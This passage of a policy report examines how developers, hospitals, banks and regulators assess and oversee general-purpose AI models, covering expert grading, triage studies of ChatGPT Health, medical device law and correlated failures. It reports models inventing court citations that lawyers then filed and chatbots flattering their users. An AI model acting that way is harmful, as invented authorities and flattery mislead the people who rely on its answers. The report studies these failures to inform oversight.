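| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional dependence on the model | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's own guides, though they look more impressive than the specialists' results. The 39% drop that the specialists found is harder to interpret than it seems, because it could mean that undesired replies fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

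The specialists agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of the replies. Their disagreement doesn't overturn the improvement, since random disagreement affects both models' scores and usually makes the difference between them look smaller. But it leaves OpenAI with a choice that expertise can't settle. Suppose a user writes that she is tired of living. One psychiatrist may want the model to give her a crisis number at once, while another may want it to ask what she means first, in case the number ends the conversation. In a clinic, each psychiatrist would follow her own judgement. OpenAI has to pick one approach, or some mixture, and train it into a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

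### Finance, law and education

OpenAI's work on health is weak evidence of whether it could recognise a bad summary of a borrower's accounts. GDPval, a test it released in September 2025, is more relevant. Professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers and financial analysts, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and others in the same occupation compared the models' results with a person's. GDPval has about 30 tasks per occupation, compared with 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, and does not cover teachers.

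Developers couldn't simply copy HealthBench for these fields either. Legal criteria would have to differ by jurisdiction, and a new ruling could make some of them wrong. Lending has an advantage over medicine because banks eventually learn which borrowers repaid. If banks shared those results, a developer could check its experts' opinions against them. A teacher can say whether the model's comments on an essay are accurate, but it may take months to learn whether they helped the pupil write better. Anthropic's contract with American schools leaves such judgements to the school, but that doesn't give Anthropic expertise in teaching.

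### Whether the model can supply the expertise

A developer might argue that it doesn't need to employ many doctors because its model was trained on more medical text than any doctor has read. That would be true only if the model could get the facts right, detect its own mistakes and account for local practice.

The case is strongest on facts. Fierce Healthcare reported that Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford group that evaluates medical AI, wrote on LinkedIn that models were already scoring close to 100% on multiple-choice tests, which often use questions from doctors' exams. But medical facts change, and a model may have been trained on many more pages recommending the old treatment than the new one. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested models on 12 kinds of revision to medical guidelines, and two clinicians independently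 checked 300 of the answers. The failures followed a pattern. A model that searches current literature, as ChatGPT for Clinicians does, should do better, but the developer still needs someone who knows which guidelines have changed to test whether the search works.

HealthBench offers some evidence that models can recognise mistakes, since GPT-4.1 grades answers about as consistently as physicians do. But it grades them using criteria that physicians wrote. Without such criteria, a model checking its own answer may repeat its mistake. A grader from another company helps only if it doesn't share the mistake, and it may well have learned from the same outdated pages.

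Monitoring live conversations has the same problem. OpenAI reports that the share of health answers with at least one suspected factual problem fell by 71% in two months. That is encouraging, but the company gave only the relative drop, and its software would have missed, in both months, any error it didn't recognise.

In OpenAI's June comparison, physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to fit its advice to the local healthcare context less often than other physicians did. A model can also prompt the user for missing details. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe tests in which a simulated patient withholds details to check whether the model does this before giving advice. Asking the kidney patient about her kidneys might have prevented the mistake.

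But the physicians in OpenAI's comparison and the people judging them saw only a written conversation, so the judges couldn't mark a reply down for ignoring a ward's rule that the conversation didn't mention. A nurse may not think to mention the rule to the model either, because to her it is just how things are done. Her hospital could add its rules to the model's instructions, which may well be the best solution, but then the hospital's staff are supplying the expertise. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues have a commercial reason to prefer cheap automated tests, but they still call expert review essential for judging whether a model suits local clinical norms.

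The model's knowledge is a good reason to employ fewer doctors for routine checking, but not to do without doctors entirely, because a company that knows no medicine can't tell when its model is confidently wrong.

### The experts' role after release

OpenAI's physicians keep working after a model's release. The company says a physician reviews a new example answer every few minutes and that the feedback goes into later tests. But reviewing examples is different from investigating harm. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect developers to watch for changes in how a product behaves, and hospitals to check whether it is safe in their own work. They warn that organisations may not be able to combine what they know, because each keeps its data to itself. A panel physician who could recognise a dangerous pattern at once might therefore never see the cases that make it up.

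Developers leave responsibility for individual answers to the professionals who use them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* help page says clinicians remain responsible for all care decisions and should verify information independently. Clinicians can reject a bad answer, but they can't stop the product from giving it to someone else.

Advisory councils have a wider view but no more power over decisions. In October 2025, OpenAI set up an eight-member council on well-being that included specialists in psychology, psychiatry and how people use computers, according to Becker's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' job as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy use, and states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

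In January 2026, the council's members unanimously opposed OpenAI's planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on it and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI's age-detection system did mistake about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

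The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March, after staff, investors and advisers objected. The council may have influenced the decision, but its unanimous opposition in January hadn't been enough, even though OpenAI had chosen its members to advise on this subject.

There is a reasonable case against giving such a council a veto. Its members don't answer for the company's other obligations, and eight specialists in well-being may give too little weight to what adults want for themselves. OpenAI could still give them a larger role than they have now, for example by letting them see reports of harm and requiring managers to answer their objections in writing before a launch.

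## Assessing risk sector by sector for a model with no single purpose

An expert who recognises a dangerous answer still has to work out how often the model will give it and how much damage it will do. Engineers who build brakes, pacemakers and aircraft do this with a standard risk assessment. It begins with a statement of what the product is for, which the developer of a general-purpose model can't easily give.

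### The steps of a risk assessment

The assessor first writes down the product's intended purpose (the use its maker offers it for) and its operating domain (the conditions its maker has designed and tested it to work in). Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that every safety case, the documented argument that a product is safe enough, should describe this domain. The idea is most familiar from self-driving cars. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow, so its maker might approve it only for dry motorways.

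The assessor then lists the hazards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023), defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm. A hazard's risk depends on how likely it is and how severe the harm would be, and assessors often multiply the two to rank hazards. They add controls for the worst ones, such as an alarm or a speed limit, and then estimate the remaining risk. If it is higher than they are prepared to tolerate, the maker has to change the design, narrow the operating domain or keep the product off the market.

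Khlaaf also warns against treating a product as safe because it does what its maker wanted. A chatbot meant to calm anxious patients may be so effective that it persuades a man having a heart attack to stay in bed.

### A health example from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to offer a medical triage app, which tells people how soon they need care. The numbers in this example are invented.

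The app's purpose is to help adults choose between resting at home, booking an appointment, seeing a doctor within a day or two, and going to an emergency department. Its operating domain is adults in the United States who write in English about their own symptoms and can get to a hospital. The app refers children, pregnant women and anyone thinking of suicide to other services.

One hazard is under-triage, where the app tells someone who needs emergency care to wait. The user may have left out a symptom, a relative may have told him it was nothing, or the model may give too little weight to a symptom it has identified. At worst, this causes death or permanent injury, so the assessor gives it the highest severity. The opposite hazard is over-triage, where the app sends people who only need rest to hospital.

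The expected number of serious injuries a week is

N × e × u × a × h,

where N is the number of conversations, e is the share that are emergencies, u is the share of emergencies the app under-triages, a is the share of those users who follow the advice, and h is the share of them whom the delay seriously injures. With a million conversations, 1% emergencies, 10% under-triage, half of users following the advice and 2% of those injured, the answer is 10. Each percentage point of under-triage adds one serious injury a week.

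As a control, the developer has the app ask anyone who mentions chest pain or breathlessness two fixed questions and show the emergency number if the answers are worrying, regardless of the model's own assessment. Suppose this cuts under-triage to 2%, which leaves two serious injuries a week, but also wrongly sends 3% of the other 990,000 users to emergency departments. The developer would cause 29,700 needless visits to prevent eight injuries, or about 3,700 visits for each injury prevented.

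Whether that is tolerable depends partly on what people would do without the app. Advice to wait may seriously harm someone who would otherwise have phoned a nurse, but it makes little difference to someone who would have stayed at home anyway.

Sending a nurse only the cases in which the model reports low confidence would be cheaper, but it could miss emergencies that the model misjudges. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the researchers asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in each decision. Of the 1,665 available ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged.

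In practice, N is large. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice to patients, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% (about 13% of all adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The other quantities are much harder to estimate, because a developer rarely learns who followed the advice or what happened to them.

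### The argument that a general model can't be assessed

If the developer replaces the triage app with a general-purpose model, the first step fails. "Helps people with whatever they ask" is an honest statement of purpose, but it doesn't rule out any use. The possible hazards are endless, and the result of an error can range from a bad rhyme to a death. The two fixed questions about chest pain would make no sense if a novelist asked for help with a deathbed scene.

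Khlaaf argues that the risks of general models are "intractable" to evaluate because the models have so many applications and no defined operating domain. She compares them with aircraft. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, and do not certify vehicles in general.

She has a further worry that applies even to a model with one use. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails and replace it before it wears out. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so studying the design won't reveal how often the model will underrate an asthma attack. Many techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software don't carry over to models either. Someone assessing the triage app could therefore complete every step and still have only a rough idea of u.

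The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard principles, but that nobody can properly test "undefined systems like 'AGI'" for safety, according to an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an imagined system more intelligent than anything yet seen. They want researchers to build well-defined and well-scoped systems instead, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

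The argument is stronger against AGI than against the models now on sale. ChatGPT exists, so anyone can test how well it does triage, but OpenAI can't show that it has tested all the ways people use the model. Gebru and Torres also devote much of their paper to links between the pursuit of AGI and the eugenics movement, but those links don't determine whether engineers can test a product.

### Assessing each use separately

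Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and thinks it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating general models for every conceivable task first. Her framework lists 17 fields of application, including health, law, finance and conservation. Within each, the assessor considers who uses the system and whom it affects, how errors or attacks could get into it, which groups might suffer most, and what the organisation could lose.

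This is a good reply for declared uses. OpenAI, for example, sells ChatGPT to patients and to clinicians, and its *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, introduces agents that operate healthcare software. No one checks the answers a patient gets, whereas a clinician may catch a mistake and an agent might enter one into a record that other people then trust. Separate assessments might cover these three uses, which a single assessment could hardly do.

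Undeclared uses are harder to assess. A conversation about recipes, for example, can become one about health when the user mentions an allergy. ChatGPT Health began as a separate space within ChatGPT, with its own memory and extra privacy protections, and ChatGPT would suggest moving there if a user raised a health question elsewhere. But among people who had access to the space, more than 70% of health conversations happened outside it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

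In July, OpenAI responded by letting users bring their connected medical information into any conversation. This is convenient and may improve answers, since ChatGPT can now consider a patient's kidney disease when she asks about something else. But it removes the boundary that an assessor would have used to define the operating domain.

A developer can still discover undeclared uses. If monitoring shows that thousands of people ask a homework tool about their medicines, the developer can add that use to its list and assess it. A modest number of assessments might cover most conversations this way. The method works badly where the developer can't see the conversations. It also misses rare uses, which may be the most dangerous. For example, it could miss the few people who ask a general model how to adjust a ventilator.

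Separate assessments for each sector are most useful where someone can enforce limits on how the model is used. A hospital can limit a tool to trained staff and a fixed set of tasks. A consumer app that invites people to ask anything can't do the same without refusing many harmless questions.

A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee better results either. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line. In the study, both models sent all five emergency cases to hospital, while the symptom checker recommended a call with a nurse for one of them, a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure. The symptom checker classified every non-emergency correctly, but both models were too cautious about a kidney infection. Five emergencies are too few to rank the tools. But because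 the symptom checker follows rules, its maker can look for the rule that failed and correct it.

### The study of ChatGPT Health

The best-known independent test of a general model in one sector is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. It used 30 medical scenarios from 21 clinical areas, each written once with only the patient's symptoms and history and once with added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers collected 960 responses by running each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

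Three physicians rated the urgency of each case on the same four levels as the triage app above. In half the cases only one level was right, and in the other half two neighbouring levels were acceptable.

ChatGPT Health did best with patients of intermediate urgency. When only one triage level was correct, it chose that level in 93% of responses about patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of responses about patients who should see one within 24 to 48 hours. But it under-triaged patients in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (52%), recommending that they see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses (65%), usually by suggesting an ordinary appointment, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

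The 64 emergency responses came from only four cases, all of either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In one response the model wrote that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, then that he was "still speaking in full sentences". In a further test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it made no such error in 128 responses.

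Running one case 16 times shows how consistently ChatGPT Health fails on it, but adds little information about other illnesses. The 52% is therefore good evidence that the model mishandled a particular asthma case, but a poor guide to how often it mishandles emergencies in general.

When a friend or relative played down the symptoms, the recommendation changed in 13% of the borderline cases, compared with 3% otherwise. Including laboratory results and other findings raised accuracy from 55% to 78% overall, but most people at home don't have them. Race and sex had no significant effect, though there was too little data to rule out a meaningful one.

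The results on suicide are more troubling because they concern a control, a banner with a crisis line that ChatGPT Health could display. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case gave only his symptoms and in none when the case also included normal test results. It appeared in four of 14 suicide-related cases, and more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one. An assessor who simply recorded the banner as a control would have badly overestimated how much it reduced the risk.

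The number of people affected is easy to get wrong. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), published two days before ChatGPT Health launched, gave 40 million as the number of people using ChatGPT as a whole for health care each day. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own hospital, applied that figure to ChatGPT Health in its press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo that people still had to join a waiting list to use ChatGPT Health at the time of the study.

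### How the test format affected the result

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company argued that in real use, users and the chatbot ask each other further questions, and the answers can change the advice. The researchers had told the model to choose a level even if it would normally ask something first.

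OpenAI had an obvious interest in this reply, but independent researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney tested a similar idea. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They presented the cases either in the original wording or as a patient might describe them, and had the models either pick a triage level by letter or answer freely. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the free answers into triage levels. The table gives the results for the four emergency cases.

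| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, under all the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style | One letter only | 21% |

Changing the format alone could therefore triple the measured failure rate. All the free-text answers counted as failures fell into the "24 to 48 hours" category, but many told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to an emergency department if certain signs appeared. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, which a four-level scale cannot record.

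For the triage app, the choice of format would change the estimate from 17 serious injuries a week to 50. But a patient told to go today is less likely to be harmed than one told to wait two days, so h would fall as u rose. An assessor who took either failure rate from the table without adjusting h would get the wrong answer.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region, so these results don't rule out problems with it. In an earlier version of their paper, they claimed that natural conversation fixes the models' triage, but they withdrew this as a general claim after testing the original cases. Overall, free-form answers to patient-style questions were 79% accurate, compared with 82% for answers to the original prompt. Because the models produced new answers for each format, the researchers can't fully separate changes in the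 advice from changes in how it was scored.

One failure persisted in every format. When the asthma case gave only symptoms, the six models chose the emergency department in at most a third of their answers, and ChatGPT Health did so in one of 16. Either all these models underrate this kind of asthma attack, or the original physicians were too strict. The one physician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought the original physicians were too strict. Competent doctors can thus disagree about whether the hazard occurred, which makes it hard to count.

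Newer models may do better. OpenAI reports that in June 2026 its physicians judged that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or the need for a referral less often than physicians did. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* separately tested models on breathing problems and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Each percentage is based on 50 responses, so the differences are imprecise. Neither result replaces the missing experiment, in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers before anyone scores its advice.

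### Intended purpose and medical device law

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need a safety evaluation before sale, like a medical device. Whether the law already requires one depends largely on what the maker says the product is for.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that physicians helped shape how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician. A regulator has to distinguish between a diagnosis and advice to go to hospital, although a patient with chest pain may not notice the difference.

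American law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intention from the product's label, advertising, design and circumstances of sale. In 2016 Congress exempted software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle, and some software that makes recommendations to health professionals who can check the reasons for themselves. The FDA relaxed its guidance on both exemptions in January 2026. The exemption for professionals doesn't cover software that advises patients, so a developer that advertised a chatbot as a way to find out whether you are having a heart attack would have trouble staying outside device law. A developer that offers a chatbot for help with "everyday questions" is in a much stronger position, even if people ask both chatbots the same things.

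The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also depends on the maker's intention, as shown in its labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. It covers software intended for uses such as diagnosis, monitoring or prognosis. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside body's approval, and the requirements are strictest where a wrong decision could kill someone. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving some of this software to lower risk classes. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of the first release of ChatGPT Health, and its wider launch in July covered only the United States.

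Under both systems, a developer can reduce its obligations by describing its product vaguely. The law relies on the developer's stated intention for a good reason, since a law based on actual use would classify search engines and encyclopedias as medical devices. But the rule was easier to defend when a product's design limited what people could do with it. A manufacturer could not plausibly claim that a blood-pressure monitor had no medical purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model can truthfully say that it has other uses.

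A middle course would be to require a risk assessment once a developer knows that a medical use has become common. OpenAI could hardly claim not to know, since it reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. It would be hard to decide which of those conversations count as medical advice, and what to do about developers that avoid checking how their models are used.

### Banks and their suppliers

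Banks assessed the risks of models long before today's chatbots existed. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance telling banks to establish what each model was for, test whether it suited that purpose, have people independent of its builders challenge it, and keep checking it in use. The guidance also covered models from outside suppliers. The method works well for credit scores because a bank can compare the predictions with the loans that went bad.

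The 2011 guidance covered models that produce quantitative estimates, so it fits poorly with the analyst's summary of a borrower's accounts, which is prose. Such a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the footnote about overdue loans. In April 2026 the federal banking regulators replaced the guidance with a version that excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. Banks are still responsible for managing the risk, but they have to decide for themselves how to adapt the older methods.

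The EU has also tried to deal with banks' dependence on the same few suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for financial firms since January 2025, lets regulators designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's servers, regulators may therefore be able to oversee that use without overseeing Anthropic, which trained Claude.

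The United Kingdom has similar rules, under which the Treasury designates critical suppliers. In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury hadn't yet designated any and urged it to act on major AI and cloud suppliers. These rules are the closest that any sector has come to overseeing general-purpose models as infrastructure. But a financial regulator assesses how a failure would affect banks and has no reason to assess the effect on other users, such as hospitals.

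### Invented cases in court

Law has the most visible record of errors. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Such errors continued after the danger became widely known. In a 2025 case before the High Court in London, 18 of the 45 authorities that one side cited did not exist. That September, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated.

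Citation errors in court filings are unusually easy for an assessor to study. The opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to check citations, the judge's clerk can do so in minutes, and the court publishes the result. No opposing party checks the advice a kidney patient gets at home. Citation errors are also simple to control, because the lawyer only has to look up each case before filing.

The public record mainly shows the errors that are easiest to catch. If a model overlooks the precedent that would have won the case, nothing in the brief looks wrong, and the client may never know. A tenant who drafts her own defence with a chatbot has no licence to lose and may have no access to a legal database. A developer that judged its legal risks by counting court sanctions would therefore see much of the fabrication but almost none of the omissions.

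### What frontier safety frameworks cover

The largest developers also have their own policies on severe risks, called frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each capability triggers. These policies are the closest thing developers have to a published risk assessment for the whole model, but they cover only a few dangers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also covered harmful manipulation. Anthropic's framework focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on AI that could automate AI research. OpenAI defined the severe harm it aimed to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

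These lists leave out the kidney patient, the borrower and the tenant, for sensible reasons. Help with making a nerve agent is dangerous in any field, so the developer can test for it without knowing who the customers are. The harm could also be so large that a company shouldn't wait for the first case. Developers deal with ordinary errors through usage policies and tests such as HealthBench.

But those other measures are weaker than a framework, which commits the developer, at least on paper, to hold back a model or add safeguards when it reaches a certain capability. When OpenAI released HealthBench, it did not commit to withholding models that scored below a set threshold, so it can publish a disappointing result and still release the model.

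Small harms can also add up to the total that the frameworks treat as severe. In the triage example, an under-triage rate of 50% would lead to serious injuries for 2,600 people a year, scattered across the country, with different doctors and different explanations. OpenAI's 2025 criteria focused on harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so these injuries would probably not have qualified. A health assessment would have to cover them, and the developer might not have made one.

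### Failure in every sector at once

A complete set of sector assessments would still leave out what happens when the same model fails everywhere on the same day.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different program to prepare discharge letters, and each program fails independently on one day in a hundred. On average, ten hospitals a day have to write their letters by hand, and the number almost never exceeds 30. If all 1,000 use one model with the same failure rate, the average is still ten, but all the hospitals have to write their letters by hand on the same one day in a hundred.

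Each hospital's own assessment would be the same whether the hospitals used separate models or shared one. It would record an outage one day in a hundred and a plan to borrow staff from a neighbour. With a shared model, that plan fails whenever the hospital needs it, because the same outage leaves the neighbour short of staff too. Backup plans in courts, banks and schools may fail at the same time.

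Ordinary software has already failed across many sectors at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world that had little in common except this supplier.

Customers also have to plan for a model being suspended, as Anthropic's Fable 5 was in June 2026. A hospital can wait out an ordinary outage, but if a suspension has no clear end, it has to consider switching to another model, and its risk assessment of the old model won't apply to the new one. The new model may be better at summarising notes and worse at drug doses. The hospital's staff would have to repeat their tests at the same time as the suspended model's other customers, and the new model's developer might not have enough computing power for all of them.

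A suspension may also protect one sector while harming another. If a developer withdrew a model because criminals could use it to break into computers, a hospital that used it to write discharge letters would lose it too. People assessing the model's risks in health care wouldn't have predicted the withdrawal, because the reason had nothing to do with health. Someone would have to compare the danger of leaving the model running with the harm of withdrawing it from everyone who relied on it, and few people outside the developer would know who those customers were.

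When a model fails across several sectors, errors are harder to notice than outages. If a new version starts leaving out footnotes about overdue loans, it may also leave out footnotes in medical records and contracts. The bank may blame a difficult set of accounts, and the hospital may blame a badly scanned page. Each would record a minor fault, and only someone who saw both reports would suspect the model.

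One advantage of concentration is that a developer that runs a shared model can repair a fault once, after someone has found it, whereas a thousand separate programs would each need their own repair.

Customers can prepare for an outage by keeping a second supplier ready, as long as the two models run on different cloud companies' servers. A second supplier is less reliable protection against errors. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, models from three different companies all tended to rate the symptom-only asthma case as less than an emergency. If the original physicians were right about that patient, a hospital that compared two of those models would often have seen them agree on a wrong answer.

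## How responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and regulators

A hospital knows its patients, staff and rules far better than the company that trained the model it uses. Hospitals, banks and schools could therefore oversee their own use of models under their existing regulators, which would leave developers with much less to oversee.

### The argument for oversight by deployers

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is marketing a product or trying to trick an employee into giving up her password. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect the employee better than a rule inside the model could.

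Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be impossible for developers to manage the risks of a general model in every setting, because developers can't know all the settings in which people will use it. They would usually put control at the lowest possible level, with users and deployers. They add that most high-risk sectors already have strict rules, which apply whether or not anyone uses AI.

For a hospital, the argument comes down to four premises:

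1. The hospital knows the context in which its staff use the model.
2. It can see what happens to the patients.
3. It already has a legal duty to treat them properly.
4. It can refuse a product that isn't good enough, or stop using it.

If all four are true, the hospital has the means and the motive to oversee the model, and its regulator can step in if it fails.

Developers would keep some duties on this view, since Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for them. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws on harms that generative AI causes now or soon will, such as deepfakes. The essay also explicitly excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover the soldier's unit.

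Self-driving cars are the essay's main example of safety and commercial success going together. Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor partly credit light regulation by several agencies, any of which might have taken a company off the road. But Waymo both develops its driving system and runs the taxi service, so one company is responsible for the design, for monitoring the cars in use and for crashes. When a hospital uses AI, three or four organisations may share that work.

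### What hospitals and banks can check

Knowing the context helps a hospital only if it has the staff and data to test a model in that context. The US health department's technology policy office (ASTP, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, mostly to estimate which inpatients were at risk. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 82% assessed accuracy, 74% assessed bias and 79% monitored the programs after installing them.

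Those figures are encouraging, but fewer hospitals tested all or most of their models, so the 82% may include hospitals that tested only one model in ten. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes an earlier survey that asked a narrower question. In 2023, 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had used their own data to check the models for accuracy, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were among the more likely to run local tests. Hospitals were less likely to test billing models than inpatient-risk models, although billing is one of the fastest-growing uses.

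The surveys cover programs that are much easier to check than a general-purpose model. If a program predicts which patients will deteriorate, the hospital can later count how often it was right. If a general-purpose model writes a discharge letter, there is no single outcome to compare the letter with. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly argues that American agencies developed their rules for systems with a set task, such as screening job applicants, and that many of the features those rules rely on are no longer relevant to generative models.

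In a 2024 survey of 2,174 American hospitals, 31.5% already had generative AI in their electronic health records and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Hospitals see outcomes that developers can't, but each one sees only a few. Suppose an assistant suggests a dangerous dose in one of every 5,000 discharge letters, and a hospital writes 10,000 letters a year. The hospital can expect two such errors a year, and its staff may blame each on a tired doctor. If an update doubles the error rate, the hospital can expect four. But if errors are independent, it would have a 14% chance of seeing four or more even without the update, so it could conclude little from four errors. Across 1,000 such hospitals, the update would raise the yearly total from about 2,000 to about 4,000, while chance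 alone would rarely change it by more than 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that a harm can be hard to trace to its cause. They contrast transport, where people can usually tell that a product failed, with social media, where researchers still disagree about the products' effects. Some AI harms look more like those of social media. A later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, concedes that the harmful effects of chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers.

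When a kidney patient asks a chatbot about her tablets at home, she is the only person there to check the answer, and she has no training and no way to compare her case with anyone else's.

Deployers can be legally responsible for what they use a model to do. A patient can sue a hospital over a negligent discharge letter no matter who or what drafted it, and an American lender must give its reasons for refusing credit even if an algorithm made the decision. These duties give deployers a reason to check a model's output, but not the means to do so.

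Some customers have more power to refuse a product than others. European banks have strong formal rights. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires contracts for critical or important functions to let the bank and its regulator inspect and audit the supplier. The bank must also have a plan for leaving. American regulators recommended similar terms in their 2023 guidance on suppliers, but acknowledged that a bank may lack the bargaining power to get them. Inspecting a supplier's security and backups also wouldn't reveal that a model leaves out footnotes about overdue loans.

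Hospitals depend heavily on the companies that supply their electronic records. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had models from their records supplier. A hospital can easily decline an optional AI assistant, but if the supplier builds the assistant into the records system, refusing it may mean replacing the whole system.

### What developers tell their customers

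To oversee a model, a deployer needs to know how the developer tested it, where it tends to fail, when it changes and what has gone wrong elsewhere. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 developers disclose. It scored each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with 34 on the resources used to build its main model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release.

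Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic. Two scorers separately judged each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 verdicts and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could contest their scores.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall may be partly due to a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made several others stricter. IBM scored 95, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The table shows the subjects that matter most to someone overseeing a model in use.

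| Subject | What the indicators cover | Average | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | How much people use the model, where and for what | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Impact | Which products, companies and governments use it, and with what benefits | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| Monitoring after release | Reporting of incidents and flaws, and user feedback | 43% | 57% | 43% | 71% |
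| Acceptable use policy | The rules on use and how the company enforces them | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

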